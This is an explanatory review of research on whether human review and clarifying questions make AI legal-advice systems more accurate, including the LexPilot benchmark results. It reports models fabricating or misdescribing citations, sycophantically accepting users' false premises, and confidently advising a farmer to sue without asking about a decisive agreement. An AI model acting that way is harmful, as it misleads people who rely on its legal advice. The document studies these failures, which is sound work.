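# Whether human correction makes AI legal-advice systems more accurate and reliable

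## What legal-advice systems do and where a person can correct them

A legal-advice system is an AI system that applies the law to the facts of a particular person's situation and gives a conclusion about their legal position. The user may be a member of the public, an adviser at a charity or a lawyer. Most current systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. These models make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who supplies facts to the system, checks its output or corrects it before anyone relies on the result. Researchers can measure whether that person improves the answer, though it is easy to measure the wrong thing.

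### From question to answer

In an invented case, a tenant moves out on May 31 and her landlord keeps the $1,500 deposit, saying the apartment needs repainting. On July 10 she asks a chatbot whether he can do that. The law in this example requires a landlord to send an itemized list of deductions within 30 days or return the whole deposit. The 30 days start only when the tenant gives him her new address in writing. She did that on June 20 but does not think to mention it to the chatbot.

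A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be enough for a famous Supreme Court case but often isn't for one state's deposit rules. Research tools for lawyers therefore usually add retrieval. A search program searches a library of statutes, cases and commentary for passages that resemble the question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam and explains why it helps less in law than one might hope. Search programs mostly rank passages by similarity of wording, but the passage that governs the tenant's case depends on where she lived and when, and a neighboring state's deposit statute may read almost exactly like her own.

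Some legal-advice systems are built for advisers and lawyers, who can open the cited case and are supposed to do so. Public chatbots answer people directly, and nobody else reviews the answer before they act on it. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had put a legal question to an AI. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) asked 20 legal experts how chatbots of this kind should respond to laypeople. The experts generally preferred chatbots to help people find the right questions and the relevant facts rather than give a definitive legal judgment.

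Judgment prediction is the narrower task of forecasting how a court will decide a claim from a description of the case. Researchers like it because they can check each forecast against the court's actual decision. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 432 Chinese civil judgments in which the system must label each claim as supported, partially supported or dismissed. The three outcomes are about equally common, so a system that always gave the same verdict would be right about a third of the time. Ordinary advice has no court decision to check against, so experts have to grade it by hand, and they don't always agree. When a fourth grader rescored 48 answers for Magesh and colleagues, the new labels matched the old ones for 85% of the answers.

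### How an answer goes wrong

| Error | In the tenant's case | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody asks when she gave her new address, so the answer counts from May 31 and finds the landlord late | A question to the tenant |
| Wrong jurisdiction or rule | The answer applies a neighboring state's 14-day deadline | Looking up the law in force where she lived |
| Fabricated citation | The answer relies on a court decision that does not exist | A database search |
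| Real case misdescribed | A decision the landlord won appears as a win for the tenant | Reading the decision |
| Right rule misapplied | The system has the June 20 date and still counts from May 31 | Redoing the reasoning on her facts |

When a user leaves out a fact, the answer can be wrong for their case even if everything it says about the law is true. Davies, a criminal defense lawyer in Kansas, gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract but doesn't mention the email in which she agreed to wait another week. Zhang and colleagues call an account like hers, which omits a fact that the outcome depends on, an underspecified consultation. In a pilot study, they gave such accounts to three advanced models, which explicitly flagged that something crucial was missing in only 4% to 7% of cases and went straight to a verdict in 34% to 41%.

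Users also introduce mistakes. If the tenant wrongly writes that her landlord had 14 days and is therefore late, a model may build on that, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, ranks this as the most worrying outcome and probably the most likely. The evidence is mixed. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reviews work by Bakht Munir and colleagues, and by Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues, in which false premises made errors more common. But the research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested did best on questions with a false premise. There were only 22 of these, and at least one, about charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, was absurd, which makes it much easier to notice than a wrong deadline.

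The accuracy of AI legal answers depends a good deal on location. Damian Curran and colleagues gave 2024 models the same scenarios as if from different cities and found errors in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The error rate reached 100% for answers about one Australian residential tenancies act. Newer models will have lower error rates, but our tenant's question also depends on local law.

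Misdescribed cases are harder to spot than the fabricated citations that make headlines. In one answer, Westlaw's research tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI errors, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Demir's own experiment suggests that one way this happens is that models choose a plausible authority when the right one is missing. Each test item showed a model a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (what a court actually decided) the passage was citing. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38%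 to 86% of those items. They were mostly cheaper models running at low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better.

### Where a person can enter

A person can prevent the error by supplying the missing date before the system answers. The tenant might mention the June 20 letter unprompted, an adviser might know to ask about it, or the system might ask her when she gave the landlord her new address and whether she did so in writing. Counting from June 20, the 30 days end on July 20, so the landlord still has ten days left and the advice changes from "demand the money" to "wait, and keep a copy of the letter."

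Suppose the chatbot belongs to a tenants' advice service, and an adviser reviews each draft before it goes out. The mistakes she can catch depend on how she checks. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the nonprofit Free Law Project, Hicks (2026) says that a free database lookup exposes a fake citation, but catching a misstated case takes a careful read, and catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. None of the citation checks would turn up the June 20 letter, so an adviser who verified every source but never spoke to the tenant would approve a wrong answer.

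Review can fail in two other ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an adviser skims a confidently worded paragraph and sends it. The other is false correction, where the adviser replaces a right answer with a wrong one, for example because she remembers a 21-day deadline from before the statute changed.

The third place is the system itself, where a correction can last beyond the case that prompted it. The advice service might store the correction as a rule ("ask for the date of the new address before calculating any deadline") or add a guidance note to the library that the retrieval program searches. Developers might also use the corrected answer as an example when they train the next version of the model. People can easily read a rule or a note and delete it if it turns out to be wrong, but training spreads the correction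 through the model's internal numbers, where nobody can look it up. In each case, the correction carries over to the advice later tenants receive, even if it is wrong.

### What a study has to compare

Accuracy is how often the answer is right, but studies define "right" differently. Magesh and colleagues counted a partial answer as correct if nothing in it was false, and separately checked whether the cited sources supported it. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test by a company that evaluates AI products, requires an answer to be substantively correct with no incorrect elements. Demir objects to using accuracy as the main score because it treats a wrong citation and an unnecessary "I don't know" as equally bad, when the first can end up in a court filing and the second means an extra lookup for a lawyer.

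Reliability is whether the answer stays right across users, phrasings and repeated runs. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Two systems might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one gets the same 80 right every time and the other gets a different 80 right on each run. They are equally accurate, but only with the second could asking twice alert the tenant to a possible error. Zhang and colleagues ran every model five times and reported the average and spread, which shows how results vary between runs but not between phrasings. Demir used a single prompt for each kind of model and warns that other prompts may give different results. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) ties reliability to whether an authority supports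 the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, court and period, which is closer to accuracy as defined here.

To find out what a person adds, a study needs up to four conditions. Some invented numbers show why. An advice service takes 100 deposit questions whose right answers it knows:

- The AI alone, working from the tenants' own first messages, gets 70 right.
- The adviser alone, without AI, gets 60 right.
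- The team, an adviser working with the AI, gets 68 right.
- The AI with complete facts, and no adviser, gets 85 right.

The service could truthfully say that its advisers answer eight more questions in a hundred correctly with AI than without it, even though the advisers made the AI's answers slightly worse overall. Comparing the team with the adviser alone measures how much the AI helped, and a strong enough AI will make that comparison look good even if the adviser contributes nothing or does some harm. Measuring the adviser's contribution requires comparing the team with the AI alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the team does better than both the adviser alone and the AI alone.

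The last condition distinguishes help with facts from help with legal reasoning. Adding only facts raised the number of correct answers from 70 to 85, so perfect questioning could add roughly 15. The remaining 15 errors concern the law or its application, and more facts won't remove them. Zhang and colleagues designed their test around this comparison. For every judgment, they wrote one consultation with the dispute-critical facts and another without them, and used the court's verdict as the correct answer to both.

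### How often research tools are wrong

The best-known error rates are now out of date. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three research tools from the two dominant US legal publishers. They registered the questions in advance so that nobody could pick them to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, a definition that covers more than invented cases. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third, which is where the often-quoted range of 17% to 33% comes from. LLRX gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

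Those figures leave out answers that were merely useless. Only 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers were both correct and properly sourced, compared with 41% for Westlaw and 19% for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" at the time. Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

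Both publishers have since released newer products, Lexis Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to what a lawyer would buy today. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The closest successor to the 2024 test is the Vals AI test, run in July 2025 on 200 US research questions. LLRX reports that the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, so about one in five answers still had something wrong. Lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The two tests used different questions and products, so comparing their results can't show whether accuracy has changed over time.

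There is a longer series of measurements for fabricated citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive models behind the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were fabricated with the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are shares of citations, whereas the 17% to 33% are shares of answers, and a low rate per citation can still affect many documents. If fabrications were distributed randomly, a document with ten citations at the GPT-5.1 rate would contain at least one about half the time. The study also counted only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match, so it didn't detect real cases cited for the wrong point.

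The newest results come from document work rather than research. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November 2026, uses 120 tasks written by the legal AI company Harvey, in which a model with no internet access must produce finished legal work from a set of files. Two language models grade the work against a checklist for each task. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 27.1% of the tasks. This pattern makes the work harder to review, because nearly everything the reviewer reads will be right and any fault could be anywhere in the document.

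## Four views on whether human correction helps

People who study or run legal-advice systems disagree about who can find the one wrong paragraph in an otherwise correct document. Professional bodies and advice charities mostly rely on an expert reviewer. Researchers who build tests of legal consultation put more weight on getting the facts from the client before the system answers. Critics of human oversight doubt that reviewers catch much and think their presence makes bad systems look safe. A few legal scholars have begun to ask whether a strong model might do better if people left its answers alone.

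### Expert review makes legal AI safe to use

The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most US states follow, said in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers may use generative AI but must check its output, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers should rely on AI, points out that this duty has little to do with trust. A lawyer who thinks highly of a research tool still has to verify its output, though she may check less if earlier testing gave her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results."

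In Britain, the team behind Caddy holds a similar view. Caddy drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and a supervisor approves each draft before the adviser sees it. A local Citizens Advice group developed Caddy with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). The incubator's guide, *Introducing Caddy*, gives the purpose of the check as "ensuring advice accuracy and reliability." At a Scottish charity event described in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), an audience member asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. Stuart Pearson, who was presenting Caddy, replied that the supervisor was "a crucial safeguard."

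In the case of the tenant's deposit, a model that applies a neighboring state's 14-day deadline writes just as fluently as one that applies the right deadline, so the tenant can't tell from the draft that the deadline is wrong. A housing specialist knows the law independently of the draft and may spot the error at once. She is also answerable for the advice. Pearson made this point about immigration advice, which requires accreditation in the UK, saying that Caddy can fit the rules because a supervisor working under the organization's accreditation validates what it writes.

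Supporters of human correction differ in how much they claim for it. Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, wrote only that "we're trying to mitigate AI hallucination and risk," according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. The government's own case study, DSIT's *Caddy*, lists as a lesson learned that humans in the loop do mitigate both. But its quality figure, that 80% of drafts could go to advisers without revision, measures the AI's drafting, not how many of the other 20% the supervisors caught.

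The law firm Carlton Fields accepts that lawyers are the safeguard but rejects review after the fact, and it bars generative AI from legal research and written advocacy. It argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has skipped educating herself in the subject and is therefore less ready for a judge's questions. If the firm is right, review works best for people who could have done the work themselves. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) draws a similar but milder conclusion from research on law students, that AI is most useful where lawyers can assess its output independently.

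### The larger gain comes from the client's facts

Researchers who build interactive consultation systems start from the problem that clients leave out important facts. When Zhang and colleagues had 16 students describe court cases from memory, those without legal training included 68% of the key details and the law students 87%, in messages of similar length. Clients usually omit facts unintentionally, because knowing which ones matter requires knowing the law they are asking about. Our tenant, for example, has no reason to think that a letter with her new address affects her deposit.

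*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) presents a system built on this idea. If a question is incomplete, the system asks the user for the missing information and offers possible answers to choose from before it gives legal advice. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on Chinese and US law, requires more of a system. Clients mix what happened with what they believe about it, so a competent consultation has to "examine and reframe the client's story, not merely restate it." For example, a tenant who writes that her landlord is late has already drawn a legal conclusion, and a good interviewer would ask for the dates she based it on.

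This makes asking questions part of legal reasoning. Somebody has to know why the new address matters before they can ask when the tenant sent it. Asking the wrong questions may even make a system less accurate. In dialogues that Zhang and colleagues constructed, models that had asked about the wrong things predicted verdicts less accurately than models that had asked nothing.

A reviewer may be able to repair advice that lacks facts nobody asked the client for. An adviser who knows deposit law, for example, might notice that the draft never mentions an address and phone the tenant. But she would then be asking a clarifying question herself, and the improvement would come from the tenant's answer. The researchers do not rule this out. Their benchmarks test how systems question clients and don't compare this with expert review, and Zhang and colleagues say that models developed from their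 work must not replace human lawyers.

### Human oversight is a weak safeguard that shifts blame

The fullest statement of this view predates today's chatbots. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, on how officials should supervise algorithms. Some of these algorithms produce the scores that some US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the algorithm gives a particular recommendation. He found three approaches in the policies and thinks none of them works.

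| What the policy demands | Green's objection |
|---|---|
| No important decision may rest "solely" on an algorithm | A rubber stamp is enough to comply |
| An official must have discretion to depart from the algorithm | People often reject good recommendations and follow bad ones |
| Oversight must be "meaningful": the official can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information | No policy defines "meaningful," explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even when people have training and instructions to verify |

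Green's examples come mostly from policing and the courts. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendations, but frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. Green acknowledges that people sometimes catch mistakes, citing one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he argues that most of the evidence points the other way and that policymakers rarely look at it.

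Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with tools they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can't improve decisions without influencing them, and there is no reason to use one that may only accompany decisions judges would have reached anyway. He adds that when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line official instead of the agency that chose the system.

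Green opposes letting algorithms decide without people. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. If officials constantly needed to override the algorithm, he would have the agency fix it or stop using it.

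In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a similar criticism of policymakers who respond to a machine's weakness by adding a person, as if the person's strengths would simply fill the gap. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap," after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control and warns against making that person a scapegoat. An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest calls the human operator a "liability sponge." The Law Gazette describes a related problem in legal practice, where many people and tools now help produce a document but legal responsibility is still meant to rest with one named person.

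Some errors in legal advice should be easier to catch than the ones Green had in mind, because a lawyer can read the cited case, while a police officer can't look up whether a risk score is right. But a reviewer with 40 drafts in her queue may not read the case. Other legal errors, such as the tenant's missing letter, give a reviewer just as little to check as a risk score does.

Luminance, which sells contract software, makes a version of the argument aimed at law firms. Its article *Human-in-the-Loop Won't Save You* describes a "verification myth": lawyers check AI output at the end of long workflows and against hard deadlines, and they get less reliable as checking becomes routine. The article proposes building accuracy into the system, which is how Luminance advertises its own software, including an automatic verifier. The description of working conditions is plausible, but the article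 gives no error rates for lawyers or for the verifier. Luminance also concedes that a lawyer will always want to check the output.

### Routine changes to a strong model's answers may do harm

In law, the clearest suggestion that people might be better left out comes from *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025; first circulated in 2023). Choi and Schwarcz compared law students' exam answers with GPT-4's. With basic prompts, the model did about as well as a mediocre student, but with the best prompts it beat both the average student and the average student who had AI help. They took this as a hint that leaving people out altogether might one day be better for some tasks, but they weren't calling for unsupervised legal advice.

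A reviewer who improves a weak model's answers can make a better model's answers worse. She might, for example, repair half of the wrong answers she sees and spoil one in ten of the right ones. If the AI gets 60 answers out of 100 right, she repairs 20 and spoils 6, so the total rises to 74. If a better model gets 90 right, she repairs 5 and spoils 9, so the total falls to 86. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the better model there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

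The numbers are invented, and real reviewers may behave differently. A sensible reviewer might make fewer changes as the drafts improve, or concentrate on the answers that look doubtful. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, but a reviewer who introduces errors into a few minor answers and stops one disastrous court filing may still be worth having.

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues for removing people from some important decisions, though she doesn't focus on legal advice. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she says lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms when they should compare it with the people it would replace. Where AI does better, she thinks the law should sometimes require its use and even "prohibit human intervention." She gives the example of aviation, where planes may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation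 if they use autopilot. But the quality of legal advice is harder to measure than an autopilot's altitude, because lawyers can disagree about whether advice was good.

Test results give this view some support. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that, in a blind comparison of answers to students' questions, law professors preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time. That result doesn't show that a professor's corrections would make the AI worse. Jeremy Kahn notes in Fortune (2025) that results also depend on how people and AI work together. In a study he describes, doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than doctors or ChatGPT alone, but reversing the order gave worse results than ChatGPT alone.

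Even the people closest to this evidence have not settled on automation. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Daniel Schwarcz now argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform lawyers without it, and that with newer tools they are starting to do so clearly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also reports that AI help made people faster and more accurate at a legal task. These gains don't show what the lawyer adds to the AI. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, who has compared AI with human judges, told an audience that he still finds human involvement essential, especially in close cases.

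### Where the views fit together and where they part

These views are largely compatible because they concern different points in the process. A tenants' advice service could have its chatbot ask about the new address, have a housing specialist review the draft, and test whether her changes help. It could then stop routine review for the kinds of question where her changes don't help. Pearson supports supervisors, but he also said that Caddy's team planned to automate "consistently correct responses." The bar association's allowance for earlier testing is also close to Green's demand for evidence, although Green wants evidence about the reviewer as well as the tool.

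Reviewers may also serve purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish correcting errors from other roles a person can play, including justifying a decision, being accountable for it and protecting the dignity of those it affects. A tenant might reasonably want someone to be accountable for the advice she receives, even if that person rarely improves it. That would still be a reason to keep reviewers if they were found not to improve accuracy, but it would then be wrong to claim that they make the advice safer.

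The real disagreement is about what to do when nobody has good evidence for a particular task. The bar association and Caddy's team would use the AI and keep the reviewer. Green would hold the system back until its operator could show that the oversight works. Lobel would compare the AI with human performance and might take the person out if the AI won. Better evidence on these questions would narrow the gap:

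1. Do clarifying questions make predictions more accurate, and how much of the gap to complete facts do they close?
2. Do systems ask for the facts that matter, and can clients supply them? A perfect question is no use if the tenant has lost the letter.
3. Is a lawyer working with AI more accurate than both the lawyer alone and the AI alone?
4. Do reviewers remove more errors than they add, and does that change as models improve?
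5. Do expert corrections improve the system's later answers? If so, a reviewer who adds little to today's case could still be worth paying for.
6. In advice services where staff check the AI's answers, does the advice that reaches clients get better?
7. When required lawyer review has missed errors in court filings, did the lawyers skip the check, or did they check and fail to see the problem? The first would leave more of the case for review intact, though Luminance would say that skipped checks are exactly what busy lawyers produce.

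## Whether clarifying questions make predictions more accurate

Asking our tenant about her new address improves the advice only if that is the right thing to ask about and the system uses the answer well. The most thorough evidence so far comes from LexPilot, a judgment-prediction test that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. Ten models predicted the outcomes of the same 432 cases under three conditions: with decisive facts missing, after questioning the client, and with complete facts. Eight of the ten predicted more accurately after asking questions, but on average asking questions produced only about a quarter of the improvement that complete facts did.

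### How the test works

The cases come from a public database of Chinese judgments and cover 36 common types of civil dispute, with 12 cases of each type. Chinese judgments set out the facts the court found separately from its reasoning. The researchers identified the disputed point from the reasoning and the details that decided it from the facts. A language model then wrote the two consultations for each case, one with those details and one without, as conversations between the plaintiff and a lawyer. Both conversations had the same number of turns. Two experts with master's degrees in law reviewed all 864 conversations, partly to make sure the incomplete versions didn't reveal the outcome.

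In one consultation from the team's pilot study, a farmer who wanted to sue a neighbor left out a fact that could decide the case. The neighbor had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field, and the farmer wanted their value, 4,500 yuan. The farmer mentioned that the two had just signed an agreement settling a quarrel over sheep, but not its terms for the cornstalks. If the agreement gave the cornstalks to the neighbor, the farmer probably had no claim. One model still replied that the farmer could "absolutely" sue and listed the documents to take to court.

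In the main test, each model predicted the outcome of every case under three conditions:

- **No questions.** The model read the incomplete conversation and had to give a verdict.
- **With questions.** The model read the same conversation but could first question the client for up to three rounds, one question at a time. It could also skip the questions if it thought it knew enough.
- **Complete facts.** The model read the complete conversation and had to give a verdict.

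Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plays the client. It is given the key facts of the case and told to answer only what the model asks and to say when it doesn't know. The legal experts tested this simulated client on 72 cases. It gave a sufficient answer to 94% of their direct questions and revealed more than it should have in about 3% of those replies. Plaintiffs often ask a court for several things, so the 432 cases contain 657 claims. The models had to predict whether the court supported, partially supported or dismissed each claim.

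### What the scores mean

If a court awards the tenant half of her deposit, a prediction that she would get all of it is wrong, but it would be more wrong if the court had awarded her nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the models with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement for categories that have a natural order:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of claims on which the court gave verdict *i* and the model predicted verdict *j*. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the model's predictions were shuffled at random among the claims. It equals the number of claims with verdict *i* times the number of predictions of *j*, divided by the total number of claims. The weight wᵢⱼ is (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)², where *k* is the number of categories. With the three verdicts numbered in order, the weight is 0 for a correct prediction, 1/4 for a prediction one step off, and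 1 for confusing "supported" with "dismissed".

Suppose a court supported four claims, partially supported four and dismissed four. Two hypothetical models each predict each of the three outcomes four times, and both get eight of the 12 claims right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 8 |
| One step off | 4 | 0 |
| Opposite verdict | 0 | 4 |
| Total penalty | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
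| Penalty expected by chance | 4 | 4 |
| Kappa | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 1 − 4/4 = 0 |

The chance penalty is the same for both. Shuffling would put, on average, 4 × 4 ÷ 12 = 1.33 claims in each of the nine combinations of verdict and prediction. Four of those combinations are one step off, with a penalty of 1/4 per claim, and two are opposites, with a penalty of 1 per claim, so the expected penalty is 1.33 × (4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1) = 4.

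Both models are right two-thirds of the time, but Model B's mistakes are so serious that it scores 0, no better than shuffled predictions. A model that always gave the same verdict would also score 0. A kappa of 0.518 therefore means that the model's total penalty was 48% of what chance would produce, not that 52% of its predictions were right.

### How much of the gap questions closed

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete facts | Share of gap closed |
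|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 | 19% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 | none |
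| LawLLM-7B | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 | none |

The last column shows the gain from questions as a share of the gain from complete facts. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.087 out of a possible 0.215 (40%), GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.051 out of 0.195 (26%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 0.071 out of 0.235 (30%). Across all ten models, questions added an average of 0.041, and complete facts would have added 0.160.

Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that scores with questions were on average 23.84% lower than scores with complete facts. This figure does not measure how much the questions helped, because the models had already scored most of their points before asking anything.

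The drops for MiniMax-M3 and LawLLM-7B are too small to show that asking questions hurt accuracy. MiniMax-M3 fell by 0.012, while its scores typically varied by about 0.03 across five runs of the same test. LawLLM-7B, a small model built for Chinese law, did poorly even with complete facts, so getting missing facts through questions could not have raised its score much. Claude Opus 5's gain is several times larger than its variation between runs. However, that variation reflects only randomness in the models' answers, and a different set of cases might change the scores more.

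Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as each other before asking questions and when given complete facts, but Claude's score rose considerably more after it asked questions. The two models seem about equally good at applying the law to a full set of facts, so the difference probably lies in what they asked or how they used the answers.

Missing facts also matter more in some areas of law than in others. In family cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.733 with complete facts but only 0.498 after asking questions. Lease disputes, the type closest to our tenant's, are grouped with sales, loans and insurance, and the three models from US companies scored lowest on this group. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.326 there even with complete facts, so its predictions would have been poor even if its questions had recovered every missing fact. Each group contains between 48 and 96 cases, and the scores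 are noisy. On tort cases, for instance, LegalOne-8B scored higher after asking questions than with complete facts.

The client in the main test answers promptly and accurately. In a further experiment with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers made the client less helpful. In one version, the client answered the first relevant question vaguely and supplied the fact only if the model followed up. In another, the client gave an incomplete or mistaken answer and corrected it on the next turn without prompting. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague client and to 0.450 with the one that corrected itself.

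Zhang and colleagues describe these declines as limited. They are small compared with the whole score, but they removed most of the gain from asking questions. With the mistaken client, Claude Opus 5 kept only 0.019 of the 0.087 it had gained from questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 0.031 of 0.071, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept 0.007 of 0.051. Some of the mistakes may have come in the last round, when the client had no turn left to correct them. Even so, it is not unusual for a tenant to say first that she gave her address "when I moved out" and then remember that it was June 20.

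### Questions that find or miss the decisive fact

A model that chooses its own questions will ask both useful and unhelpful ones. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues constructed conversations with the same three models on all 432 cases. They showed each model the missing facts, but not the verdict, and had it write questions meant either to elicit those facts or to avoid them. The simulated client answered three questions in each conversation. A checking model confirmed that the targeted conversations recovered every missing fact and the off-target ones recovered none. The model that wrote the questions then predicted the verdict in a new session, using only the conversation.

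| Model | Off-target questions | No questions | Targeted questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.386 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.373 | 0.428 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.303 | 0.357 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

Targeted questions raised the scores by 0.104 to 0.131, and off-target questions lowered them by 0.045 to 0.055. If the chatbot asks our tenant what color the walls were, how long she had lived there and whether she took photographs, it gets a longer account that still lacks the June 20 letter. On this evidence, its answer is likely to be worse than if it had asked nothing.

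The experiment doesn't show why, but three explanations are plausible. After reading three questions and answers, a model may assume the account is complete and commit more firmly to its prediction. It may also give too much weight to minor details because someone asked about them. Finally, the simulated client is instructed to say "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Plaintiffs generally have to prove their claims, so a model might treat that reply as a gap in the evidence and lean toward predicting dismissal.

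The conversations with off-target questions are also longer than those with none, and length alone may make models less accurate. To test this, researchers could add conversations of the same length in which the client only repeats itself. If scores also fell in those conversations, the wording of the questions would matter less than Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

The drop is also close to a worst case, because all three questions were deliberately unhelpful. When the models chose their own questions in the main test, no model's score fell by more than 0.012. These results give a service reason to stop its chatbot from asking questions merely to look thorough, but not to forbid every question that might turn out to be unhelpful.

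The targeted questions are unrealistically good because the model was told what to look for, but they give a rough idea of how much could be gained from better questions. For Claude Opus 5, moving from its own questions to targeted ones would add 0.039, and moving from targeted questions to complete facts would add another 0.089. The second gain is also larger than the first for the other two models. So a good part of the shortfall remains even after the client has supplied every fact the researchers marked as missing.

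One reason may be that the complete conversation gives the model a full account, whereas the targeted one adds corrections to the end of an incomplete account. A system might recover some of the loss by rewriting the client's whole story to include the new facts before reaching a conclusion, but LexPilot did not test this.

### Better methods of asking

LexPilot gives every model the same simple instruction to ask questions when it needs to. *InfoGatherer* (Taranukhin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate way of choosing questions and deciding when to stop. Its legal test uses 211 multiple-choice items in the style of the US bar exam. The researchers reduced each item to a vague opening query, and a model playing the client revealed the other facts only when asked.

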